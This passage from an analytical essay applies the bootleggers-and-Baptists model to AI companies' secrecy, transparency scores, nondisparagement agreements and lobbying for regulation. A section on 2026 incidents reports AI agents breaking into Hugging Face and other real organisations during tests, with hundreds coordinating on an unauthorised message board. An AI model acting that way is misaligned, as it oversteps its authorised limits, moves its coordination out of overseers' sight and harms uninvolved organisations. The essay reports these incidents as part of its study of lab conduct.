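Shevlane calls the protection a developer gets from this expense a "compute moat". It helps the developer's safety team, because nobody can easily obtain an unmonitored copy, and its sales team, because customers have few alternatives. He does not claim that OpenAI planned it this way, and the arrangement may have begun as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus. Cameron expected the moat to last "a year, at best".

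He was right about wealthy competitors. Huawei, DeepMind, a South Korean company, and Microsoft with Nvidia all trained comparable models and kept them private. AI21, which had held back its larger version of GPT-2, and Cohere in Canada each began selling access to a model like GPT-3. Both adopted rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane found that in AI21's terms of use, the company's own name often linked to OpenAI's Charter.

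These competitors did little harm from a Baptist's point of view. Shevlane points out that the strategy needs no monopoly as long as everyone with a powerful model guards against misuse. OpenAI's commercial team had more reason to be unhappy, because Cohere's customers were paying a competitor. By publishing the paper, OpenAI had shown wealthy rivals that an expensive project would work, and the expense did not deter them. To slow them down next time, OpenAI would have to publish less about how it built the model, as well as keeping the weights closed.

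### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for giving no further details about the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. Three years earlier, OpenAI had disclosed GPT-3's size and described its training text.

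The report still contains a good deal. OpenAI included GPT-4's scores on dozens of examinations, a long account of the model's risks and a new set of tools for testing models, which it released as open source. It also showed that it could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. One such prediction used an equation of this form:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

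Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *L* is the model's final error in predicting text, and the constant *c* is the error that no amount of computing would remove. A graph plots the error against computing power on a scale where GPT-4's total is 1, so readers can see how reliably larger models improve but not how much computing power GPT-4 needed. Someone with Leahy's worries would probably have hidden the trend first, since it shows every laboratory that spending more will pay off. OpenAI argued that accurate predictions of future capabilities are important for safety. That is a good reason to publish the trend, but it doesn't justify hiding the total.

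For each omitted item, one can ask whether a company would have left it out if it cared only about safety, and if it cared only about competition. The table gives the best safety argument for each omission. The last column is a judgement that others could reasonably dispute.

| Omitted item | Best safety case for omitting it | What a competitor would gain | Which motive would be enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
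| Model size | A record figure may spur others to build something bigger in a hurry | An estimate of what each query costs OpenAI | Competition |
| Rest of the architecture | An efficient design makes an unmonitored copy cheaper | The same savings | Either |
| Hardware | Details of the computers might help someone steal the weights | Ways to run many chips together efficiently | Competition; safety for some details |
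| Training compute | The figure gives other laboratories and governments a target to race towards | Knowledge of how much to spend | Competition |
| Dataset construction | Someone who knows the sources could plant harmful text in them | A guide to collecting the same data | Competition; safety for some details |
| Training method | Others could build an equally capable model without the safeguards | Less trial and error | Either |

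The safety and competitive arguments for withholding the architecture and the training method are almost the same, because both depend on slowing imitators. Although the Baptist worries about careless imitators and the bootlegger about capable ones, omitting these details from a paper slows them all. An outsider therefore learns little about OpenAI's motives from these two omissions.

Part of a training method also makes the model safer, such as the stage where people rate its answers and developers use the ratings to improve its behaviour. A Baptist should want rivals to copy that part. OpenAI named this technique in the report and described other measures it had taken to reduce harm, so it did not keep every part of training equally secret.

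The safety case for hiding the training compute is much weaker. Publishing the number could help regulators decide which models to watch, and it would be no use to criminals. It might also have encouraged a race, since Robin had worried that the scaling papers might encourage governments to invest heavily in computing. But GPT-4's results, which OpenAI was advertising at the time, would have encouraged a race as well.

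The dataset is the hardest omission to defend on safety grounds. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI had joked that the 98-page report disclosed nothing about it. He said people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and that he would not trust a self-driving car that had trained without snow. Worries about planted text might justify withholding particular sources, but not a general description of the data.

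OpenAI may also have hidden the dataset to avoid lawsuits. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing companies that had trained image generators on their work. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent asked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, whether legal liability was a reason for not disclosing the data. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether the company could say definitively that the data included no pirated material. Avoiding lawsuits saves money, but unlike a rent, the saving does not depend on keeping rivals out, so Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists do not cover this motive very well.

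### Which reason weighed more

In the same interview, which The Verge published the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding information. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop, and many companies wanted to do the same thing. He expected safety to become a more important reason as models became capable of causing great harm.

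He similarly told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment". In a public conversation that April, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), the interviewer asked him whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or from "a business necessity to get cash in from Microsoft or others". He answered that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the main reason, and that the field was still in a "competitive phase" (STVP, *Open source vs closed source AI*, 2024).

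These answers are good evidence because they did not flatter the company. A chief scientist who wanted to use safety as an excuse would have ranked it first. The answers also suggest that OpenAI would have omitted most of the same details if nobody there had worried about misuse. But OpenAI gave both reasons in the report without ranking them, so people who read only the report could have thought the two counted equally.

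Long before OpenAI had competitors to fear, Sutskever expected it to become less open. OpenAI (2024) published part of an email from Sutskever to Elon Musk in March 2024, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. UPI (2024) dates the email to 2 January 2016, less than a month after the company's launch. Sutskever was responding to an article about AI that improves very suddenly. He reasoned that if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, a laboratory that shared everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI, though everyone should still benefit from the results, and Musk replied "Yup".

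OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it had good reason to choose this one because, according to Fortune (2024), Musk's lawsuit accused it of having effectively become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft. But Sutskever was writing privately to colleagues at a non-profit with nothing to sell, so he was unlikely to be inventing a public excuse. His email is therefore better evidence of an early safety motive than OpenAI's Charter, which appeared two years later and addressed the public.

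In the same email, Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI's early openness therefore served its self-interest as well as its ideals, since it helped the company compete for staff. In 2023 Sutskever said to Vincent about OpenAI's original approach, "Flat out, we were wrong", but the email shows that he already regarded full openness as temporary in 2016.

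His forecast that everyone would find open-sourcing AI obviously unwise within a few years, which he fully expected, has fared worse. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Altman said OpenAI was on the wrong side of history about openness and that he favoured publishing more of its research. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shocked the industry with a powerful open-weight model. Altman's remark didn't commit OpenAI to anything, but it shows that the danger was still not obvious to everyone, even at OpenAI.

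### How the two predictions fare

The evidence fits the first prediction fairly well. OpenAI gave up some revenue by supervising its customers, but its largest acts of restraint, withholding GPT-3's weights and GPT-4's technical details, both protected its business. Neither case shows whether OpenAI would have withheld a dangerous model if selling it had been much more profitable.

The second prediction was that companies would extend withholding from risky information to valuable information, and use safety to justify it. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding much more than in 2019, and it gave safety as one of its reasons. The withheld details included training compute, which is far more valuable to competitors than to criminals. But ordinary trade secrecy explains the same omissions, and Sutskever's answers support that explanation. The bootleggers-and-Baptists model adds to it only if the safety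 argument made the secrecy easier to get away with.

Most early reactions to GPT-4's secrecy were negative. William Falcon, the chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that OpenAI had every right as a business to keep the details secret, but that the decision set a bad precedent and would make it harder for ethical researchers to suggest fixes. He accepted the bootlegger's commercial reason more readily than the Baptist's safety reason. Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at a British think tank, said OpenAI's reasons were good, but that individual companies should not be making such decisions. She wanted independent third parties to examine the risks.

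OpenAI wrote in the report that it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A company worried mainly about misuse could share a lot with trustworthy people who do not compete with it, while one worried mainly about rivals would share less, since details leak and advisers change jobs. How much OpenAI shared with these outside parties would therefore be better evidence of its motives than what it left out of the public report.

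GPT-4 also helps distinguish the commercial explanation from Shevlane's. OpenAI had no more control over how readers used its ideas in 2023 than in 2020, but this time it kept many ideas out of the paper. The danger had grown, and OpenAI had seen how many laboratories followed GPT-3. But those laboratories were also its competitors, and according to Sutskever, competition mattered more than the danger.

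## How a safety norm can be diluted or captured, and the evidence that it has been

By 2023 OpenAI was citing both safety and competition as its reasons for secrecy about GPT-4. A company dilutes a safety norm of this kind when it keeps citing the norm but reduces what it requires to what is cheap or profitable for the company. Capture means that the company takes control of a norm meant to restrain it, by deciding what the norm says or how staff apply it.

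The third prediction was that companies would publish less about safety when publishing cost them money. They might give a safety reason for keeping a commercial secret, or withhold a finding because it embarrasses them. The safety researchers who would normally object may stay quiet because the companies pay them.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a score out of 100 for how much a developer tells the public about its foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many purposes. A developer earns one point for each item of information it discloses. The items cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and what happens once people use it.

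The index measures openness in general, and only part of it concerns safety. It counts every item equally, so a company gains as much by reporting how much water it used in training as by reporting its risk tests, and it loses a point for withholding any detail, whether dangerous or harmless.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and researchers for the other six |
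| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

In the index's first year, the researchers searched public documents themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked 19 developers for reports, and 14 supplied them. Many companies included information they had never published, which explains much of the rise in scores.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies for reports, but only seven wrote them. The researchers compiled six more from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and extra disclosures raised scores by nearly 10 points on average. There seems to be no 2026 edition yet, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para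 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results in October 2026.

### How much of the fall is real

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but both the companies and the questions had changed. Four new companies entered the index and averaged about 22 points. The nine companies scored in both years lost only 5 or 6 points on average, calculated from the changes listed by Wan and colleagues and in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Among these nine, Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while IBM gained 31.

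These changes were not measured on a fixed scale, since 55 of the 100 items were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged. The researchers also made some items stricter. A developer could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

A company's score also depends on its effort. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal facts that no outsider would have found. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of its five-point drop.

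The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed a year earlier.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | Nothing about its size |
| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as the supplier of computing | Nothing |
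| OpenAI | How staff and software detect misuse, and when it warns or bans users | A remark that the model can refuse some image requests |
| Meta | The kinds of harmful content considered for Llama 2 | Nothing similar for Llama 4 |

Most of these lost disclosures concern how a company built its model. Only the last two are about safety in the ordinary sense, and they fit the prediction best. OpenAI's 2024 account of its defences was general, and it is hard to see how a spammer could have used it. This weakens the reply OpenAI might make, that a detailed account would help people evade those defences.

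A falling score shows that a company is telling the public less, but not why. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies spending heavily on computing may withhold details because they see it as a competitive advantage. Neither explanation requires the Baptist's motive, a sincere concern about safety. But a laboratory that had become much more worried about misuse might lose the same points.

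The researchers put more weight on each company's own choices, because scores vary so widely. IBM disclosed all 34 items about how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral disclosed none. But openness may have been the most profitable option for IBM, which was not in the same position as OpenAI. IBM spent about $10 million on its model, so its methods were probably worth less to rivals, and it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying.

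### Safety reasons for commercial secrets

The 2025 index is better evidence of motive where companies explained what they left out. Anthropic said the information for 27 items was proprietary and was withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged that it did not publish 33 items, and Google acknowledged the same for 30, giving specific reasons for some of them.

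Google declined to disclose how much computing power it had used in training. It said that competitors could combine the figure with the model's size and other details to get an idea of its approach, and that the same combination could help "bad actors" work out still more and might expose security vulnerabilities. The competitive reason is convincing, but the security reason is much weaker, because someone who knows the total computing power still lacks the weights, the data and the machines.

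This is a fairly clear example of a safety reason being stretched to justify withholding commercial information. Google was open about its commercial reason, though, since it mentioned competitors first and referred to trade secrets. The security argument may have made the refusal sound more responsible, but Google would presumably have refused without it.

Google said it withheld details of its training data because someone might plant harmful material in the sources. Publishing a list of websites the company plans to collect again does carry that risk, but the risk is a poor reason for withholding the dataset's total size, which the index also asked for.

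Companies were more forthcoming about how they prevent theft of their weights, even though one would expect a security-minded company to be careful about that subject. Eight of the 13, including Google and Anthropic, described their precautions. Wan and colleagues think a company could answer this question with little or no loss of security, because a general description was enough. A company worried about planted material could likewise describe its data in general terms.

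The index also contains evidence against dilution. The table gives the percentage of items that four companies disclosed on selected subjects in 2025.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and content of the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Computing power | 0 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 26 |
| Basic facts about the model | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 38 |
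| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 37 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how they built their models but scored well above average for disclosure about risks and safeguards. This suggests that secrecy did not simply spread from one subject to the next. A company with both safety and commercial motives would choose roughly this mixture, but so would a company without a safety motive if it thought that risk reports improved its reputation and training details only helped rivals.

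### Findings that are bad for business

Companies have an incentive to publish test results that make a model look good, because the results also advertise it. When they released their models, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what the models could do, but only four published tests of their risks. Wan and colleagues point out that a report on risks could increase a company's liability and help customers who sue it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also found that developers of the most advanced (frontier) models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

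This difference fits the third prediction, but the prediction is about change over time, and the evidence covers only one moment. Companies may always have disclosed less about risks. Good risk tests may also be harder to design than tests of mathematics or coding, regardless of how the results affect the company.

A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report, although it had written one for Llama 2.

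Google said it had not yet published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it had first released the model as an experiment, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI said it published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both explanations appear reasonable, since an early trial can change before the final version and a company need not write a long report about every minor update.

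Both replies show how a company can dilute a norm without breaking it. If the norm requires a card for every frontier model at general release, the company decides which models count as frontier and when a release becomes general. Yet the public could already use both models. Delaying the card hurts outsiders most in the first weeks, when they know least about the model and the company gains most from releasing ahead of its rivals.

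Developers also change models after release, so a card can become out of date without anyone noticing. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on what they disclose about such changes, and on average they earned 44% of the available points. OpenAI ranked first and Meta last. But in the 2025 Transparency Index, OpenAI ranked second to last among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, so a company's rank depends on which disclosures are counted.

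The best-known accusation that an AI lab suppressed unwelcome research concerns economics. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. WIRED cited four anonymous sources, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, who left in September. He wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

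OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, and that its rigorous analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. Briefly's summary under the same headline quotes a memo from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon argued that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was also "an actor in the world", responsible for outcomes, and should build solutions.

Kwon's argument has some merit, since a company that can reduce a harm should do more than describe it. But it is a bad rule for deciding what to publish, because governments most need to hear about the harms that have no ready solution. The accusation that OpenAI suppressed research is only moderately well supported. The named witness described a tension, the claim of suppression came from anonymous sources, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the unpublished work was sound. A research manager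 may reject a paper because it is weak, even if the company also dislikes its conclusion.

Anthropic sells similar products and has similar reasons to avoid bad economic news, but Wan and colleagues call it a leader in publishing data on how people use AI. It released an analysis of one million conversations and a study of the economic tasks people give its model. Commercial pressure evidently does not keep every lab quiet about the economy, although usage data may be less embarrassing than a forecast of lost jobs.

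Yandle's model fits the OpenAI dispute poorly. The researchers wanted to publish, so the Baptists and the bootleggers were on opposite sides. If the accusation is true, OpenAI had an ordinary conflict of interest and didn't need a coalition to act on it. The model would apply if OpenAI had called the findings too dangerous to release, but the published accounts don't mention this argument.

### Embarrassing disclosures in 2026

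Several disclosures in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the third prediction. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible and published a technical report the following month. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published its own investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised and about 700 had joined the attack.

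Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In June it had warned, in a long system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The system card is weaker evidence than the incident reports because, as with GPT-2, a warning about a model's dangers also advertises its power. Admitting that the company lost control of a model is much less useful as advertising, because a report of agents attacking strangers could easily put off a business deciding whether to let an agent use its computers.

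But the companies were under pressure to disclose, because an embarrassing report can do less damage than exposure by someone else. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI acknowledged responsibility, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Anthropic disclosed its own case soon afterwards, when journalists were looking for similar ones and concealment would have been especially risky.

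Even so, OpenAI could have issued a much shorter statement out of legal caution, and it did not have to let METR investigate. The prediction would be weakened if companies continued to publish this much about incidents that outsiders could not otherwise discover. The clearest declines so far are in smaller disclosures that few people would miss, such as OpenAI's account of how it enforces its rules. These declines give the prediction some support, but they fall well short of a general retreat from safety reporting.

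### Safety researchers on the payroll

In Shogren's account, bootleggers pay Baptists because moral arguments make a profitable rule easier to pass. AI laboratories also pay the people who make their moral arguments, through salaries and often shares. But while a bootlegger wants the churches to campaign loudly, a laboratory may want its safety researchers to speak up about a rival's open model and keep quiet about the laboratory's own product.

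From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The terms became public in May 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and described them to Kelsey Piper of Vox.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then reported that he had signed company documents giving OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, and released them from the ban on criticizing the company unless it had also promised not to criticize them.

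The threat could deter criticism without anyone carrying it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a former employee holds $1 million in shares and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing them if she criticises the company. By her estimate, criticism has an expected cost of $100,000, even if the company never intended to take the shares. She can avoid that risk by keeping quiet, and outsiders can't tell whether she is silent because she is satisfied or because she fears losing her shares.

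In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading laboratories published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. The signatories argued that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and did not have to share much of what they knew about risks. They said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

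The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked for a culture of open criticism, and for protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. It accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. In reply, OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

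The signatories' request for a way to raise warnings outside the company directly addresses capture. Even if an internal hotline passes on a warning accurately, the company still decides what to do with it. Outside evaluators face the same problem if, as Reuters reported, laboratories seek control over what evaluators may publish.

A company can influence its safety researchers without threatening anyone. A researcher who owns shares becomes richer if a new model sells well, and one who hopes for promotion may avoid delaying its release. Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. A safety team under that sort of pressure can complete every required step and still know much less than it should about the model. This also dilutes the safety norm, because the company still requires testing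 but does less of it.

The main argument for working inside a lab is that insiders have information and influence that outsiders lack. OpenAI's policy staff, for example, could argue for withholding GPT-2 before the public knew it existed. The *Right to Warn* letter relies on the same point, since its signatories could warn the public only about risks they had seen for themselves.

Influence of this kind depends on whether managers have to listen. Fortune reported that Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, so the researchers at least had access to someone with power. But about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months up to August 2024. Miles Brundage, who led a team studying how ready the world was for advanced AI, left that October, and OpenAI moved his staff to other teams.

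Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company, and he had helped write OpenAI's. He left partly because he found that they had become too restrictive for him to publish what he wanted. His case complicates a simple story about capture, because his role in writing the rules also supports the argument for insiders.

These departures also show that pay does not sway everyone. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, which is strong evidence that his concerns were sincere. But if the researchers most troubled by a company's decisions leave first, those who stay will on average be more comfortable with those decisions, even if nobody has changed their mind for money.

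*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) mentions that industry also funds research and advisory bodies that work on AI risks. Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 index said they gave outside researchers free credits to use their models. Such support can make criticism possible, because independent researchers could not otherwise afford much testing, but it can also make them cautious if they will need the same company's help the next year.

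Hiring by AI companies creates a similar difficulty. Klyman, one of the leaders of the Transparency Index, joined Google in October 2025, before the index appeared. The team said that it had already finalised the scores, that he did no further work on the project and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Nothing suggests that he favoured Google, which scored 41. But researchers who judge AI companies often have the skills those companies want, and readers can allow for this only if the researchers disclose it as carefully as his team did.

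### Anthropic's rule about its own research

In March 2023, Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it would share its safety research widely but generally would not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. A Baptist with Leahy's worries about the GPT-3 paper would recommend almost exactly this policy.

A policy of publishing safety research but withholding capabilities research would suit a bootlegger as well as a Baptist, because competitors would most like to copy the capabilities work, and publishing safety research improves the company's reputation. The policy alone is therefore weak evidence of motive.

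Research that counts as both safety and capabilities work is a better test. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. The method makes a model less harmful, but also easier to sell, and it reduces the need to pay people to rate answers. A company applying the policy selfishly would have called this capabilities research and kept it secret. Anthropic published it, but it was then a young company with no product on general sale and much to gain from recognition.

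Anthropic's later explanations sound more commercial. In 2023 it said it did not want to accelerate AI, but by 2025 it was citing competitive advantage as the reason for the 27 missing items in the Transparency Index. The two statements are consistent, because some of the items, such as energy and water use, have little to do with speeding up AI. Anthropic deserves credit for not inventing a safety reason for withholding them. Still, the statements show that its safety-based policy now covers only part of what the company keeps secret.

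Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety research. Outsiders can't tell whether its definition is self-serving unless they know which papers it chose not to publish, and why. A commercial team could gradually change that definition by arguing that publishing one useful method after another might help careless rivals.

### When safety claims serve as publicity

Critics call it "safetywashing" when a company exaggerates its commitment to safety to win approval, by analogy with "greenwashing", the use of misleading environmental claims. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, lists several methods, such as focusing on a convenient idea of safety or confusing safety with other qualities that customers like. She also warns that exaggerated claims can make genuine efforts harder to recognise.

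De and colleagues studied 75 safety documents from three major chatbot companies. They found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who would answer for failures. The companies presented risk as large and urgent, and described internal committees and continuous testing as the way to manage it. De and colleagues conclude that this language strengthens the companies' authority and limits outside oversight.

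In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) make a related criticism about chatbots that behave like people. They argue that when a user is harmed through a relationship with such a chatbot, describing the harm in terms of safety presents it as a malfunction or the user's mistake. They prefer to speak of accountability, which directs attention to how companies design these products and to outside regulation. Accountability is likely to cost companies more, since a developer can fix a malfunction and keep its business model.

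Both papers are better evidence of how companies talk than of why they talk that way. De and colleagues interpreted public documents and did not compare them with what the companies did. A sincere company would also describe its committees and call its risks urgent, and it too would gain authority if people believed it. At most, the papers show that safety language can serve a company's interests whether or not the company is sincere, which is also what Yandle thought about the Baptists' arguments.

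Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has more directly accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself and dropping it as competition grew. If she is right, the safety claims were profitable for a while and then became less so. But they must also have limited the company in some way, or it would have had no reason to weaken them.

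Khlaaf's other criticism is easier to check. According to the blog Prepare for AI, she thinks Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first lets it justify withholding its tools, even from independent evaluators. She noted that the company had announced safety tools without comparing them with existing ones or saying how often they raised false alarms. Fear of misuse can explain why a company keeps a tool from the public, but not why it leaves out error rates, which would help customers a great deal without being much use to attackers.

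There is a similar argument about appointments. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page, describes the timing as more like a "PR move" than good governance. He joined during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack, about six weeks before a deadline that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general for adding a director who does not sit on the company's board. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors now meet that description. The appointment may well have improved OpenAI's image, but it also gave a safety researcher a vote. If he used that vote to object and resigned when the other directors ignored him, the publicity benefit would not last long.

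## From company practice to rules that bind competitors

A laboratory that publishes a long safety report cannot make its rivals do the same without a law. In the earlier example, the careful laboratory lost 0.75 cents a query when it took precautions alone and gained 1.75 cents a query when a law imposed them on everyone. The fifth prediction was therefore that companies would support laws that fit what they already do.

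A closed laboratory has the most reason to seek rules that bind rivals who release their model weights. A law requiring every developer to keep the power to monitor users and withdraw a model would be easy for a company with an API to follow, but it would in effect ban open weights. A Baptist might want the same law, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

### The argument about licences

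In May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate committee an agency that would license AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". Yandle applied his model to the proposal in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*.

Yandle starts with the moral appeal made by Altman, who compared AI to the printing press and signed a public letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yandle allows that the appeal may be altruistic ("who can know?"). But OpenAI would also help set the licensing standards, and rivals would then have to meet standards that suited OpenAI. Other large companies soon supported regulation too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared a licence for AI to a driving licence, and Google called for regulation across agencies and countries.

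Finally, Yandle expects AI companies and officials to meet continuously after a law passes, whereas older regulators held hearings, wrote a rule and left it alone for years. Some of the meetings would take place in "sandboxes", where companies try out new products under supervision. Each company could then see what its competitors were developing, and Yandle fears that they would behave like a cartel and bring out fewer new products. He is a long-standing sceptic of regulation and hopes that market competition will win in the end.

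Altman plays both parts in most of this account, an example of the covert mode, where the bootlegger uses the Baptists' arguments himself. Yandle may also overstate how far the companies agreed, since regulation across several agencies differs from a new agency that issues licences. By October 2026 Congress had created no such licence and passed no federal AI law, although the proposal had had a moral case and rich supporters for more than three years. This coalition has not produced the durable regulation Yandle warned about, though his model doesn't imply that every such coalition succeeds.

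The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private rules to public ones, casts safety advocates as the Baptists and AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. Their repeated warnings to lawmakers about AI make some policies seem natural and others irresponsible. Lawmakers who know little about the technology then ask the companies for help with the details, and a company can suggest legal definitions that put most of the cost on somebody else. Because the public hears about safety, it is less likely to object to the companies' self-interest.

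R Street also explains why the companies might want protection now. It reports that generative AI became about 80% cheaper after 2023, adjusted for quality, and that the technical lead has moved among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. This pressure gives large companies a reason to seek rules that raise their rivals' costs. That motive is not evidence that they sought such rules, and the strong competition suggests that any attempt to limit it had not yet succeeded.

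R Street would instead let insurers, standards bodies and paid evaluators compete to set the rules. It names the Partnership on AI as an example of existing self-governance. However, Salesforce released its GPT-2 rival in 2019 without the recommendation of the Partnership's staff. Private evaluators also know less about a model than its maker does, which is the same difficulty R Street sees for lawmakers.

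### When a company gains from a good rule

Both accounts treat a company's wish for regulation as a reason for suspicion. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows mathematically that a company can profit from a rule that also makes its product safer.

Their simplest model has two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose model and brings it to safety level β₀. A second firm adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and raises its safety to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue, with a fraction δ going to the developer:

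developer's profit = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

adapting firm's profit = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how fast each firm's costs rise. If all three equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, the equations give these results:

| Legal minimum | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
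|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the final product only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no law, each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. Both would gain if each did more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise. A law that binds both solves this problem, doubling the final safety level and raising each firm's profit by a third. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split in which both firms get something, some slightly higher pair of minimums makes both better off than having no law. They suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

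The second row of the table describes a much worse law, a weak standard that only the adapting firm has to meet. The developer can then stop spending on safety and leave all the safety work to its partner. The developer's profit rises by almost a third, while the product becomes slightly less safe. A developer that lobbied for this law would fit Yandle's description of a bootlegger very well.

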